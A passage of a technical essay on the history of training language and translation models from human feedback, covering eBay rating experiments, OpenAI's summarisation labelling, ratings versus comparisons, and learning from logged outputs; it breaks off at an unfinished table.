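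Kreutzer's post for StatNLP Heidelberg discusses a 2018 study by Wu and colleagues that combined extra text with rewards. Most of the improvement came from the extra text, and the rewards brought only marginal gains. In 2016, reinforcement learning raised the BLEU scores of Google's system, but human evaluators did not find the translations better, according to the *Neural Machine Translation* survey.

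On familiar material, better translation systems gained less from feedback than weaker ones, which is hard to explain by weakness alone. A starting model has to be good enough to sometimes produce outputs better than its usual ones, but it also needs room to improve.

The models were also too narrow, which matters more for explaining why this work did not lead to assistants. A German–English translation model given the sentence "Wie heißt die Hauptstadt von Frankreich?" will produce something like "What is the capital of France called?" It will almost never answer "Paris", and someone rating translations should give that answer one star. Even a million more ratings or a much better translation system would not change this, because rating translations does not teach a translation model to answer questions.

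Ranzato and colleagues trained three separate small networks, one to turn the first sentence of a news article into a headline, one to translate subtitles of talks, and one to caption photographs. Because the networks were separate, feedback on one network's output could not improve the other two. The translation network learned from about 153,000 pairs of sentences.

GPT-3, by contrast, had learned from web text containing stories, summaries, questions and answers, so ratings of all of them could train a single model. Breadth seems to have mattered more than size, since labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3.

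Narrowness explains why feedback on translations did not lead to an assistant, but not why feedback improved translation so little. It also applies less well to dialogue, because people can say anything to a chatbot and rate whatever it replies. For dialogue, the models' weakness is the more natural explanation, and in the discussion below the post, Christiano calls it the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

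### Did the starting model do nearly all the work?

If the starting model mattered this much, feedback might have contributed very little. Christiano, who had spent years on the method, wrote in the 2023 post that training on human feedback was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well.

Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that ChatGPT, which had just become a sensation, differed from GPT-3 mainly in its training on human feedback. He added that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own system for such training except Anthropic, which consisted largely of former OpenAI employees.

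Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved greatly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, whereas OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to developers, and the public had not noticed how good those models already were. OpenAI had also released two closely related models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested "real but modest" differences between them. On this view, supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to ChatGPT's feedback training.

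Habryka doubted that anyone could easily have written those dialogues. With feedback, a developer can discourage a behaviour, such as making controversial statements, without writing an ideal response to every prompt that might provoke it. Another commenter suggested that the two kinds of training might differ little in producing good responses and more in avoiding bad ones. If so, comparisons on ordinary tasks would understate the value of feedback to a company that had to release its chatbot to the public.

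Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved much worse than ChatGPT. Habryka took up another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since other models without such training did not have the same faults. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the effect of that training.

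Christiano and Habryka each had a reason to prefer their own answer. Christiano was responding to the charge that this research had hastened dangerous AI, so a small effect supported his defence, while a large one supported Habryka's criticism. In the best published comparison so far, InstructGPT clearly beat the model trained on demonstrations alone. Even if that result overstates the benefit of the feedback stages, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they added almost nothing.

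If Christiano is right, the method for using human judgments mattered less than the model they were applied to, and translation researchers could have had an excellent reward model and still not have produced an assistant. His view does not imply that pretraining alone would have produced ChatGPT, because people would still have had to write the good dialogues.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

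Since 2025, researchers have asked more generally whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They mostly use problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability q of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

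A base model, meaning one before reinforcement learning, might solve problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it might solve A 90% of the time and B never. Its average success rate on one attempt would rise from 6% to 45%, making it much more useful to someone who wants a single answer. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A. Researchers call this pattern sharpening.

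In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families and training algorithms, and concluded that the trained models' lines of reasoning were all already present in the base models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. Training raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt and by about 4.8 points with 4 to 16 attempts, but the base model solved more problems with 64 attempts.

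This resembles the peakiness that Choshen and colleagues had described in translation and raises the same suspicion that the reward might not matter much. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested this by comparing training that only sharpened a model's existing probabilities with training that also used a task reward. In mathematics experiments on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, sharpening alone gave limited gains, while the task reward produced larger and more stable ones. The reward is still needed to identify the right answer, even though a model may already be able to produce it.

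*KARL* (2026), which describes agents that search for information to answer questions, also provides evidence of new abilities. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the trained model did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. I don't find this conclusive, because sixteen attempts may be too few. In *What Broke & Why*, the trained model was still ahead of its base model at sixteen attempts but had fallen behind by sixty-four.

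The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to versions of a model saved partway through pretraining. This led to sharpening when the models had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. Without that step, success improved both on one attempt and within 32. The paper suggests that a model that has already seen the solutions has less left to discover.

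*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or beyond the edge of what the base model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new solutions reliable. Success rates rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, both with a single attempt and with up to 256. The result shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but here the new solutions came from the teacher. This is consistent with the view that rewards alone have trouble reinforcing solutions a model never produces.

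Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of ability as solving at least one problem that the base model could not solve with unlimited attempts. A language model can almost never meet this standard, because softmax gives every possible output a probability above zero. Training that raised the chance of a correct proof from one in ten million to one in ten would count only as a gain in efficiency, though anyone limited to a few attempts would call it a new ability.

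*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the result depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. Longer training can begin to reinforce rare solutions once it has exhausted the common ones. One project with longer training kept extending its model's range on some difficult coding tasks but made no further progress on others. Many of the experiments that found sharpening were much smaller than the training runs at leading AI companies, so they do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can add.

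The distinction between teaching a model new abilities and making its existing ones more reliable matters less for assistants than it might seem. A person using a chatbot normally sees one answer, so a better one that would have appeared on the fiftieth attempt doesn't help them. A carefully written prompt could already get GPT-3 to follow instructions, so feedback could make a large difference to users without teaching the model much that was new. A translation system already produced a translation for every sentence it received, so making its existing abilities more reliable could improve it much less.

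## Star ratings were unreliable, and comparisons were thought better

Even a capable and general starting model learns nothing useful from ratings unrelated to quality. Translation researchers mostly asked people for absolute ratings, usually one to five stars, while OpenAI asked which of several answers was best. Two translation studies from 2018 and two OpenAI studies of summarisation help to test whether the early work simply asked its raters the wrong question, because between them they vary the format of the feedback, the people who gave it and how those people were supervised.

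### The case for comparisons

Two people can agree about which translations are good and still give them different numbers of stars, because one may reserve five stars for perfection while the other gives them to anything understandable. Asking raters which of two translations is better avoids this problem, because they don't need to agree on what four stars means. The belief that people find relative judgments easier goes back at least to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

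Comparisons also fit a simple statistical model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert explains, the Bradley–Terry model gives every item a hidden strength p, which is always positive. The probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Suppose that "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" has a strength of 6, "Violent storm above the capital" 3, and "Heavy weather over the main city" 1. A reader then prefers the first to the second with probability 6/(6 + 3), or 67%, and the second to the third with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The model also predicts that the first would beat the third 6/(6 + 1), or 86%, of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Writing each strength as e^r turns the formula into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), the function inside InstructGPT's reward-model loss. The r values of the first two translations differ by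 ln 6 − ln 3, or 0.69, and σ(0.69) is again 67%.

Comparisons, however, contain no information about absolute quality. Doubling all three strengths changes none of the probabilities, so three excellent translations can produce the same probabilities as three terrible ones. This is less of a problem for training, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does.

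OpenAI had more practical reasons for choosing comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version of the project that asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10. Labellers found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently. Two good labellers often used different parts of the scale, so the team had to normalise their scores. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as labellers got used to the model's changing output. The team acknowledged that a score ideally contains more information than a comparison, but its tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful.

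Most of these reasons explain why comparisons make it easier to manage a changing group of paid workers. They don't show that a reward model learns better from comparisons than from ratings that have been properly collected and normalised.

### What eBay's customers rated

The largest early experiment with real ratings took place at eBay, which translated product titles from English into Spanish. Customers who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and were invited to rate the translation out of five stars. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) covers 148,000 such ratings of 69,412 titles, averaged where a title had more than one. After averaging, half the titles had five stars.

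To check whether the customers' star ratings were meaningful, the researchers gave 1,000 of the titles to three bilingual annotators, along with written definitions of each star level. The annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.12 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can understate agreement on star ratings because it treats four stars against five as the same disagreement as one against five. But the annotators' average ratings were also uncorrelated with the customers' averages (−0.05), and that result doesn't depend on kappa.

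Three other annotators had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with each of 2,000 customer ratings. They were much more consistent with one another, with a kappa of 0.45, but a majority accepted only 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. Customers gave one translated title, for a mixture of bean seeds, an average of one star, while the first group of annotators gave it 4.66.

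eBay's customers saw a photograph on the product page as well as the translated title, and may have been rating the product or the whole purchase instead of the translation. Some may have given false ratings on purpose. eBay had not told them what each number of stars meant. The titles were also hard to judge because many were strings of keywords with no grammar, which may be why even annotators with instructions agreed so little.

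Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a translation system on the ratings. They started with a model trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs, none of them product titles. In the table below, "imitating" means treating eBay's logged translations as if they were correct human translations.

| Training after the starting model | BLEU on product titles |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Customers' star ratings | 28.19 |
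| The same ratings, shuffled at random | 28.19 |
| Star ratings with a reward model | 28.41 |
| Imitating translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
| Imitating all the rated translations | 34.47 |

The

 system learned no more from the customers' ratings than from the same ratings shuffled at random. The reward model's predictions also had a correlation of only 0.12 with ratings left out of its training. Training the system against the reward model raised the predicted rating by about 1.5 points, from 53.9, but the translations did not improve, because the reward model greatly overrated some that had serious mistakes.

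Training the model to imitate the five-star translations improved its score by six points, but a random selection helped nearly as much, and using every translation regardless of its stars helped slightly more. The starting model had never been trained on product titles, and it benefited from training on thousands of them. Choshen and colleagues later found something similar when they gave every translation the same reward.

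The researchers also tested their methods with simulated ratings based on BLEU. Learning from a log then raised the score to 30.19, and shuffling the simulated ratings removed the gain. This suggests that the method worked and that the customers' ratings were the problem. However, the simulated ratings were for the starting model's own translations, whereas customers had rated the output of a different eBay system, so this test is weaker evidence than the shuffling experiment on the real ratings.

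### Learning from what shoppers did

The same project had more success when it used customers' clicks instead of asking for their opinions. When a Spanish-speaking customer typed a search, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and displayed their titles in Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the original search. The researchers removed some of these pairs, including those where the search and title had too little in common, and kept 164,065 examples.

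The eBay researchers assumed that a customer who clicks on a result wants that product, and that a good translation of its title will use the customer's words. Each word in a translated title earned a reward if it also appeared in the search. When one customer searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock, eBay's system correctly matched "candado" to "lock" but translated "lock" in the product title as "cerradura", which is more usual for the lock on a door. Under this reward, "candado" scored higher than "cerradura". The researchers also trained the system to imitate the logged titles, because with the reward alone it would have learned only to repeat the search terms.

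This raised the BLEU score from 28.38 to 34.52, and the paper presents it as a successful use of human feedback. Most of the gain again came from seeing product titles. Training on the same log without the search-based reward reached 34.39, so the feedback from clicks added only 0.13 points. The reward had a clearer effect on word choice. On a measure of how well titles matched customers' searches, the starting model scored 46, the best model without the reward scored 63, and the model with it scored 68.

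### Ratings and comparisons in the same experiment

After the failure at eBay, Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg asked how to collect reliable feedback. They translated 400 German sentences from TED talks with two systems each, choosing pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations on a five-point scale. Fourteen others compared the translations in pairs and chose the better one or said they had no preference. The researchers repeated some items to check whether each student gave consistent answers.

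The two formats were almost equally reliable. Agreement between students was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons on Krippendorff's alpha, which runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement and counts near misses as partial agreement. Students who made comparisons were more consistent with their own earlier answers (0.51 against 0.40) and found the task slightly easier, but with so few people the difference in consistency could be due to chance.

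Ratings have one advantage, which is that researchers can correct them for each person's habits. The usual correction is to standardise them:

z = (rating − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation

Suppose Anna gives four translations 5, 5, 4 and 4 stars, while Ben gives them 4, 4, 2 and 2. Four stars is Anna's rating for a bad translation and Ben's for a good one, but a reward model trained on the raw ratings would have to treat the two as equal. Standardisation fixes this by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Anna's average is 4.5 and her standard deviation is 0.5, while Ben's are 3 and 1, so both sets of ratings become +1, +1, −1 and −1.

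Standardising the students' ratings raised their agreement to 0.28. Comparisons cannot be corrected this way, so if one student judges mainly by grammar and another by meaning, the difference remains. But standardisation requires several ratings from each person, so it could not correct the rating of an eBay customer who rated only one title.

The researchers also tried removing inconsistent students or disputed translations:

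| Judgments included | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, as given | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All, standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Most self-consistent students only | 0.51 (8 students) | 0.39 (5 students) |
| Most disputed translations removed | 0.32 | 0.35 |

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, the 2020 paper by Kreutzer, Riezler and Carolin Lawrence, quotes only the figures of 0.51 and 0.39, and concludes from them that the common belief in comparisons "turned out to be false" for translation. That conclusion is too strong, because the figures come from eight and five students, selected with different cut-offs for self-consistency, and removing disputed translations instead puts comparisons ahead. With everyone included, the study shows that comparisons had no clear advantage in reliability, which was still a surprise.

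A reward model trained on the standardised ratings improved the translation system more than one trained on comparisons. The first raised the system's score from 27.0 to 28.1 BLEU, and the second, which used the Bradley–Terry model, raised it to 27.8. Using the ratings directly, without a reward model, gave 27.5.

When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the students' judgments with perfectly consistent simulated ones based on BLEU, ratings still produced a larger gain (1.2 points) than comparisons (again 0.8). This suggests that the difference was not due to the standardised ratings being more reliable. One likely reason is that 800 translations provide 800 separate ratings but only 400 comparisons, each of which contains less information.

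The simulation also shows that the students' disagreements made little difference. Perfect consistency would have added about 0.1 BLEU points. Keeping only the eight most consistent students nearly doubled agreement but did not raise the score. By contrast, the system reached 32.5 BLEU when the researchers dropped the reward model and scored every new translation directly against a human one, using GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. The main limit was probably the reward model's ability to generalise from so few examples. The reward model was also trained on 90,000 simulated ratings of other translations, which supplied about four fifths of its training batches. The main results include no reward model trained on the simulated ratings alone, so it is uncertain how much the students contributed to the 1.1 points.

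### How much noise training can stand

Kreutzer's two studies seem to conflict on whether unreliable ratings matter, as do two accounts of an earlier experiment. Nguyen and colleagues described their 2017 training method as "robust" to feedback with the faults of real human ratings. In 2020, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence cited the same work to illustrate "how badly" translation systems handle human-level noise.

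The experiment used simulated ratings with three kinds of distortion. The first rounded the ratings to imitate a scale with only a few levels. Six levels worked as well as a continuous score, and ratings of only 0 or 1 still improved the translations by at least a point. The second imitated raters who are consistently harsh or generous, and in most settings the system kept at least 90% of its gain. Only extreme harshness seriously reduced the gain, because it pushed most scores close to zero.

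The third distortion was random variation between raters. To make it realistic, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translations, each rated from 0 to 100 by several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A translation with an average rating of 50 could easily receive individual ratings anywhere from 20 to 80. The system learned as well as before with a fifth of this variation, but its gain fell by about 30% with all of it. For German–English, the gain fell from 2.8 points to roughly 2.

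Losing 30% of a gain is a real cost, but calling the result bad is harder to justify than calling it robust. The mathematics gives a reason to expect some robustness. Suppose a rating is the true quality R plus an error ε. If the errors average zero for every translation, the average policy-gradient update is

E[ (R + ε) · ∇ log p ] = E[ R · ∇ log p ]

Random errors in the ratings make each update less accurate, so the system needs more ratings, but on average it still moves in the right direction. Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. If raters tend to prefer longer translations, for example, training will make translations longer, and collecting more ratings will only make that result more reliable.

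Nguyen and colleagues simulated errors that were independent from one rating to the next, and noted that real errors probably depend on the sentence. At eBay, the customers' average ratings had no detectable relation to the experts', so averaging out random errors would have revealed little about translation quality. A method that tolerated noisy ratings in the simulation could therefore still fail completely on eBay's ratings.

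Comparisons might also have kept customers' opinions of a product from affecting their judgements of its translation. A customer comparing two translations of the same title would see the same photograph, price and seller for both, so liking the product would not favour either one. The Heidelberg study could not have detected this benefit because its students had no product to like. No one seems to have tried comparisons on eBay's product pages, where they could have helped most.

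### OpenAI's first labellers

OpenAI's first summarisation project used choices instead of ratings and still went wrong. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Workers hired through Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best, so they could judge several summaries after reading one long text. The team collected 60,000 choices for summaries of news articles and another 60,000 for summaries of Reddit posts.

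The researchers called the resulting models "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, although they learned to skip greetings and other irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text even better.

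The researchers suspected that some labellers were favouring summaries with copied sentences because these are quick to recognise and almost always accurate, while checking a summary's accuracy takes time. The instructions had told labellers to penalise mistakes but hadn't mentioned copying. Training on the labels did produce more accurate summaries. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found 26 of the copying model's to be accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

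Supervising workers was also difficult because the project collected labels while the model was training. Workers received new outputs continuously and had to return their answers quickly. By the time Scale identified a bad worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

Disagreement alone did not cause the failure. The same project trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive and happy way, and labellers were no more reliable on that task. Yet after training on only 5,000 choices, the model wrote continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. "Positive and happy" is a simple idea, so even people who disagree about individual sentences are probably judging the same thing. A good summary has to be accurate, complete and readable, and labellers under time pressure can end up judging only the quality that is easiest to check.

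### A second attempt with the same kind of feedback

OpenAI changed how it worked with labellers in its next project. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers before writing instructions for everyone else. They recruited through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers went through paid training in which, for some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay.

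The labellers earned an hourly wage, so they had less reason to rush. Before seeing the original post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. They then used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. Between 10 and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a common set, so the team could compare labellers, and it dismissed the weakest performers. It also collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check them.

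The two projects' agreement rates are not directly comparable, because people choosing at random agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. Subtracting the chance rate and dividing by the largest possible improvement over it puts them on roughly the same scale, shown in brackets:

| Agreement | 2019 project, four options | 2020 project, two options |
|---|---|---|
| Between researchers | about 60% (0.47) | 73% (0.46) |
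| Between researchers and labellers | 38–46% (0.17–0.28) | 73–77% (0.46–0.54) |

The researchers agreed with one another about as much in both projects, so the judgments had probably not become easier. But the labellers agreed with the researchers much more in the second project than in the first, and as much as the researchers agreed with one another.

Training on feedback also produced much better summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on human-written summaries. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, the figure was about 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries. Labellers gave 45% of that model's summaries a perfect score for overall quality, compared with 23% of human-written ones.

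Besides better labels, Stiennon and colleagues had larger models, a revised training algorithm and a more carefully filtered set of posts. They also started with a model already fine-tuned to summarise, a step that had reduced copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6% in the earlier project. But the labellers in that project had still preferred the copying model to the model that copied less in 80% of cases, so a better starting model would not have corrected their preferences.

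The clearest evidence about the labellers comes from summaries copied directly from the original posts. In the first project, labellers preferred the opening three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time. In the second, similar copying did badly on Reddit posts. Model size can't explain the difference, because copying doesn't use a language model. The most likely cause is the labellers' training and instructions, although the filtering of posts may have contributed.

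Stiennon and colleagues found that, for news articles, their own well-trained labellers also preferred the opening sentences to the human-written summaries. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the preference was strong and generally agreed with it. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The summaries were originally written as highlights for news websites, where readers could see the headline. Some of what looked like bad labelling by the first group was therefore due to faults in the summaries that the 2019 researchers had used as their standard.

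### Format or rater quality?

Both OpenAI projects used comparisons, so the format cannot explain why one produced models that copied text and the other produced good summaries. The Heidelberg study varied the format and found only small differences, mostly in favour of ratings. Together, the experiments suggest that choosing and training the raters mattered more than the format. Natasha Jaques, who had trained dialogue models on human feedback at MIT, reached the same conclusion from reading OpenAI's papers. On the podcast Talk RL, Jaques described investment in good human data as one of the "key enablers" of the method and pointed to the second summarisation project.

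Rater quality seems to have made a large difference only in the sense of how well raters understood the task. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. Comparisons in which labellers had little confidence were less useful than the others, but still better to include than to discard. Similarly, removing the less consistent students in the Heidelberg study did not improve the translations. Once raters understand the task, having more judgments seems to be more useful than having slightly cleaner ones. The second OpenAI project did better than the first at getting raters to understand the task, and both did better than eBay.

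On this evidence, judgments of translations were somewhat less reliable than the ones OpenAI later used. The second project's labellers agreed on 72% of comparisons, or 0.44 after correcting for chance, while the Heidelberg students' comparisons reached 0.24. Ties were handled differently in the two figures, so the gap is only approximate. It may help to explain the modest results in translation, but the Heidelberg simulations suggest that closing it would have helped very little with only 800 translations.

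In a 2020 paper, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence complained that the literature was full of "blanket statements" in favour of comparisons, and said that two OpenAI projects had not evaluated the reliability of the signal. Both projects had published agreement rates, but neither published a test of comparisons against standardised ratings from the same labellers, so the complaint is fair in a narrower form.

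Later tests with language models have not shown that comparisons are better. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes reward models built from a range of language models, some trained to predict absolute ratings and others with the Bradley–Terry method, which learns from comparisons. Those trained on ratings did much better, but the gap was much smaller for stronger language models, and earlier work had found the two methods about equal at around 70 billion parameters. This fits the Heidelberg result, which came from a reward model that was tiny by current standards. The extra information in a rating may be necessary only for small models, which would have given early translation researchers a good reason to use ratings.

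Developers still kept using comparisons. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, describes training on them as common practice in 2026, with ratings often kept as additional information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes the popularity of comparisons to their simplicity and their fit with models such as Bradley–Terry. It also warns that labellers may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong, and comparisons do not remove such preferences. The reward model in the second OpenAI summarisation project had learned a bias towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

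In practice, ratings and comparisons have become harder to tell apart. Many projects record how much better one answer is than another, on a scale of five or eight levels, but often reduce this to a simple preference before training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgments, keeps more of this information. Its reward models use a scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which gives more weight to pairs where the preference was strong. In earlier work, this loss had done better than the plain version. *Introspective X Training* (2026) turns comparisons into ratings, with an AI model as the judge. When documents are so similar in quality that their individual scores bunch together, the judge compares each one with seven others. The method then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results and sorts the documents into five quality levels.

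Comparisons don't have to come from paid labellers either. *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with learning from the choices that users make when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side. But a comparison is no protection against people who don't pay attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds each rater's effort, θ, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

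P(i preferred to j) = σ( θ · (rᵢ − rⱼ) )

A rater making full effort has a θ of 1, which gives the ordinary formula, while a rater with a θ of 0 chooses at random. If an attentive rater would prefer the better of two answers 75% of the time, a rater with a θ of 0.5 would prefer it only 63% of the time.

Finding raters who do make the effort is still expensive. According to Lambert, a small contract for comparison data costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. The buyer and supplier spend the first weeks refining the instructions, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of low quality.

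## Systems had to learn from logs of single outputs

Companies that run translation services and chatbots can get judgments more cheaply from their users than from paid raters. Users react to the output every day, and the company can store what each user saw and did. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence call these logs "gold mines" in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, but add that companies mostly used them for a single check of a system's performance.

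They attributed this partly to unreliable ratings and partly to the way commercial systems work. Such a system shows each user one output per input. It always picks the most probable output by its own estimate, because the company doesn't want to show customers anything worse, so it never tries alternatives. It also doesn't learn while running, partly because users might teach it to misbehave. Engineers train the next version offline, on the stored log, and test it before release.

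### Using one system's log to train another

A log contains reactions to the old system's outputs, but training has to estimate how well a new system would do. The standard way to bridge this gap is inverse propensity scoring. Write μ(y | x) for the probability that the old system showed output y for input x, which statisticians call the output's propensity. For a single input, the new policy's expected reward is a sum over all outputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by μ leaves it unchanged:

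Σ p(y | x; θ) · R(x, y) = Σ μ(y | x) · [ p(y | x; θ) / μ(y | x) ] · R(x, y)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the old system, and the log is a collection of exactly such outputs. With n logged outputs, the estimate is therefore

(1/n) Σ Rᵢ · p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) / μ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Suppose the old system translates the thunderstorm sentence as "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" 80% of the time and "Violent storm above the capital" 20% of the time, and readers give the first five stars and the second four. The average rating in the log is 4.8. A new system that showed each translation half the time would average 4.5. The formula gives this average from the old log by multiplying each rating of the first translation by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, because the log has too many of them, and each rating of the second by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. For a log of 100 ratings, (80 × 5 × 0.625 + 20 × 4 ×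 2.5) / 100 = 4.5.

Now suppose the old system always shows its top choice. The log contains 100 five-star ratings of the first translation and none of the second. The formula gives 5 × 0.5 / 1, or 2.5 stars, as if the second translation had earned no stars. Reweighting can't fix this, because there are no ratings of the second translation to reweight. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence cite two theoretical papers, from 2008 and 2010, with proofs that learning from a log without exploration is impossible in general.

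### Training on top choices anyway

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tried it regardless. Since the old system always showed its first choice, they set every μ to 1, which leaves

(1/n) Σ Rᵢ · p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

They called this deterministic propensity matching. It raises the probability of each logged output in proportion to its reward, and it can fail badly. For example, a log might contain only a good translation A of one sentence, with a reward of 0.9, and a bad translation B of another, with a reward of 0.2. The third column of the table shows the value that training tries to maximise. The last column shows the value after a repair called self-normalisation, which divides it by the total probability of the logged outputs, giving Σ Rᵢpᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

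| Probability of A | Probability of B | Plain objective | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.90 |

The plain objective is highest when the new system gives both translations a probability of 1, including the bad one. As with star ratings in REINFORCE, no reward is negative, so nothing pushes B's probability down. A translation with a reward of 0 has no effect. Engineers can stop training before the system reaches this state, but then the result depends on when they stop.

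With self-normalisation, raising the probability of B lowers the value. But Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that the repaired objective is also flawed, because it reaches its maximum when only the logged outputs with the highest reward have any probability, however small. In the last row of the table, for example, a system that almost never produces A gets the same value as one that always does. If the log also contained a translation C of a third sentence, with a reward of 0.8, maximising the objective would reduce C's probability to zero too, because A, a translation of a different sentence, has a slightly higher reward.

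Subtracting a baseline from each reward fixes the problem with C. If the baseline is the average reward, about 0.63, then A counts as +0.27, C as +0.17 and B as −0.43, so training makes only B less likely.

The log still contains no information about translations of the sentence other than B, and no adjustment of the logged rewards can supply it. When B becomes less likely, some of those other translations must become more likely, and Lawrence and colleagues point out that they may be even worse than B.

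The doubly robust objective fills the gap with a reward model r, trained on the log:

(1/n) Σ [ (Rᵢ − r(xᵢ, yᵢ)) · p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) + Σ r(xᵢ, y) · p(y | xᵢ; θ) ]

The inner sum runs over possible translations of the sentence, or in practice over a few samples. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.3 for B, 0.7 for an alternative B₁ and 0.1 for another alternative B₂. The bracket for this sentence is

(0.2 − 0.3) · p(B) + 0.3 · p(B) + 0.7 · p(B₁) + 0.1 · p(B₂) = 0.2 · p(B) + 0.7 · p(B₁) + 0.1 · p(B₂)

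The logged translation gets its real reward and the others get their predicted ones, so training moves probability from B to B₁. If the reward model had wrongly given the 0.7 to B₂, training would have moved the probability to B₂ instead, and nothing in the log would have corrected the mistake.

### How much the missing exploration mattered

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested these objectives on an older type of translation system, one that combined stored phrases and didn't use a neural network. The system translated about 122,000 sentences from German TED talks, a kind of text that was new to it, and BLEU scores stood in for users' ratings. Because the ratings were simulated, the researchers could also do what a company would not. They made a second log in which the system picked its translations at random, according to their probabilities. The system started with a score of 22.76 on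 unseen talks and gained the following:

| Objective | Log of top choices | Log with exploration |
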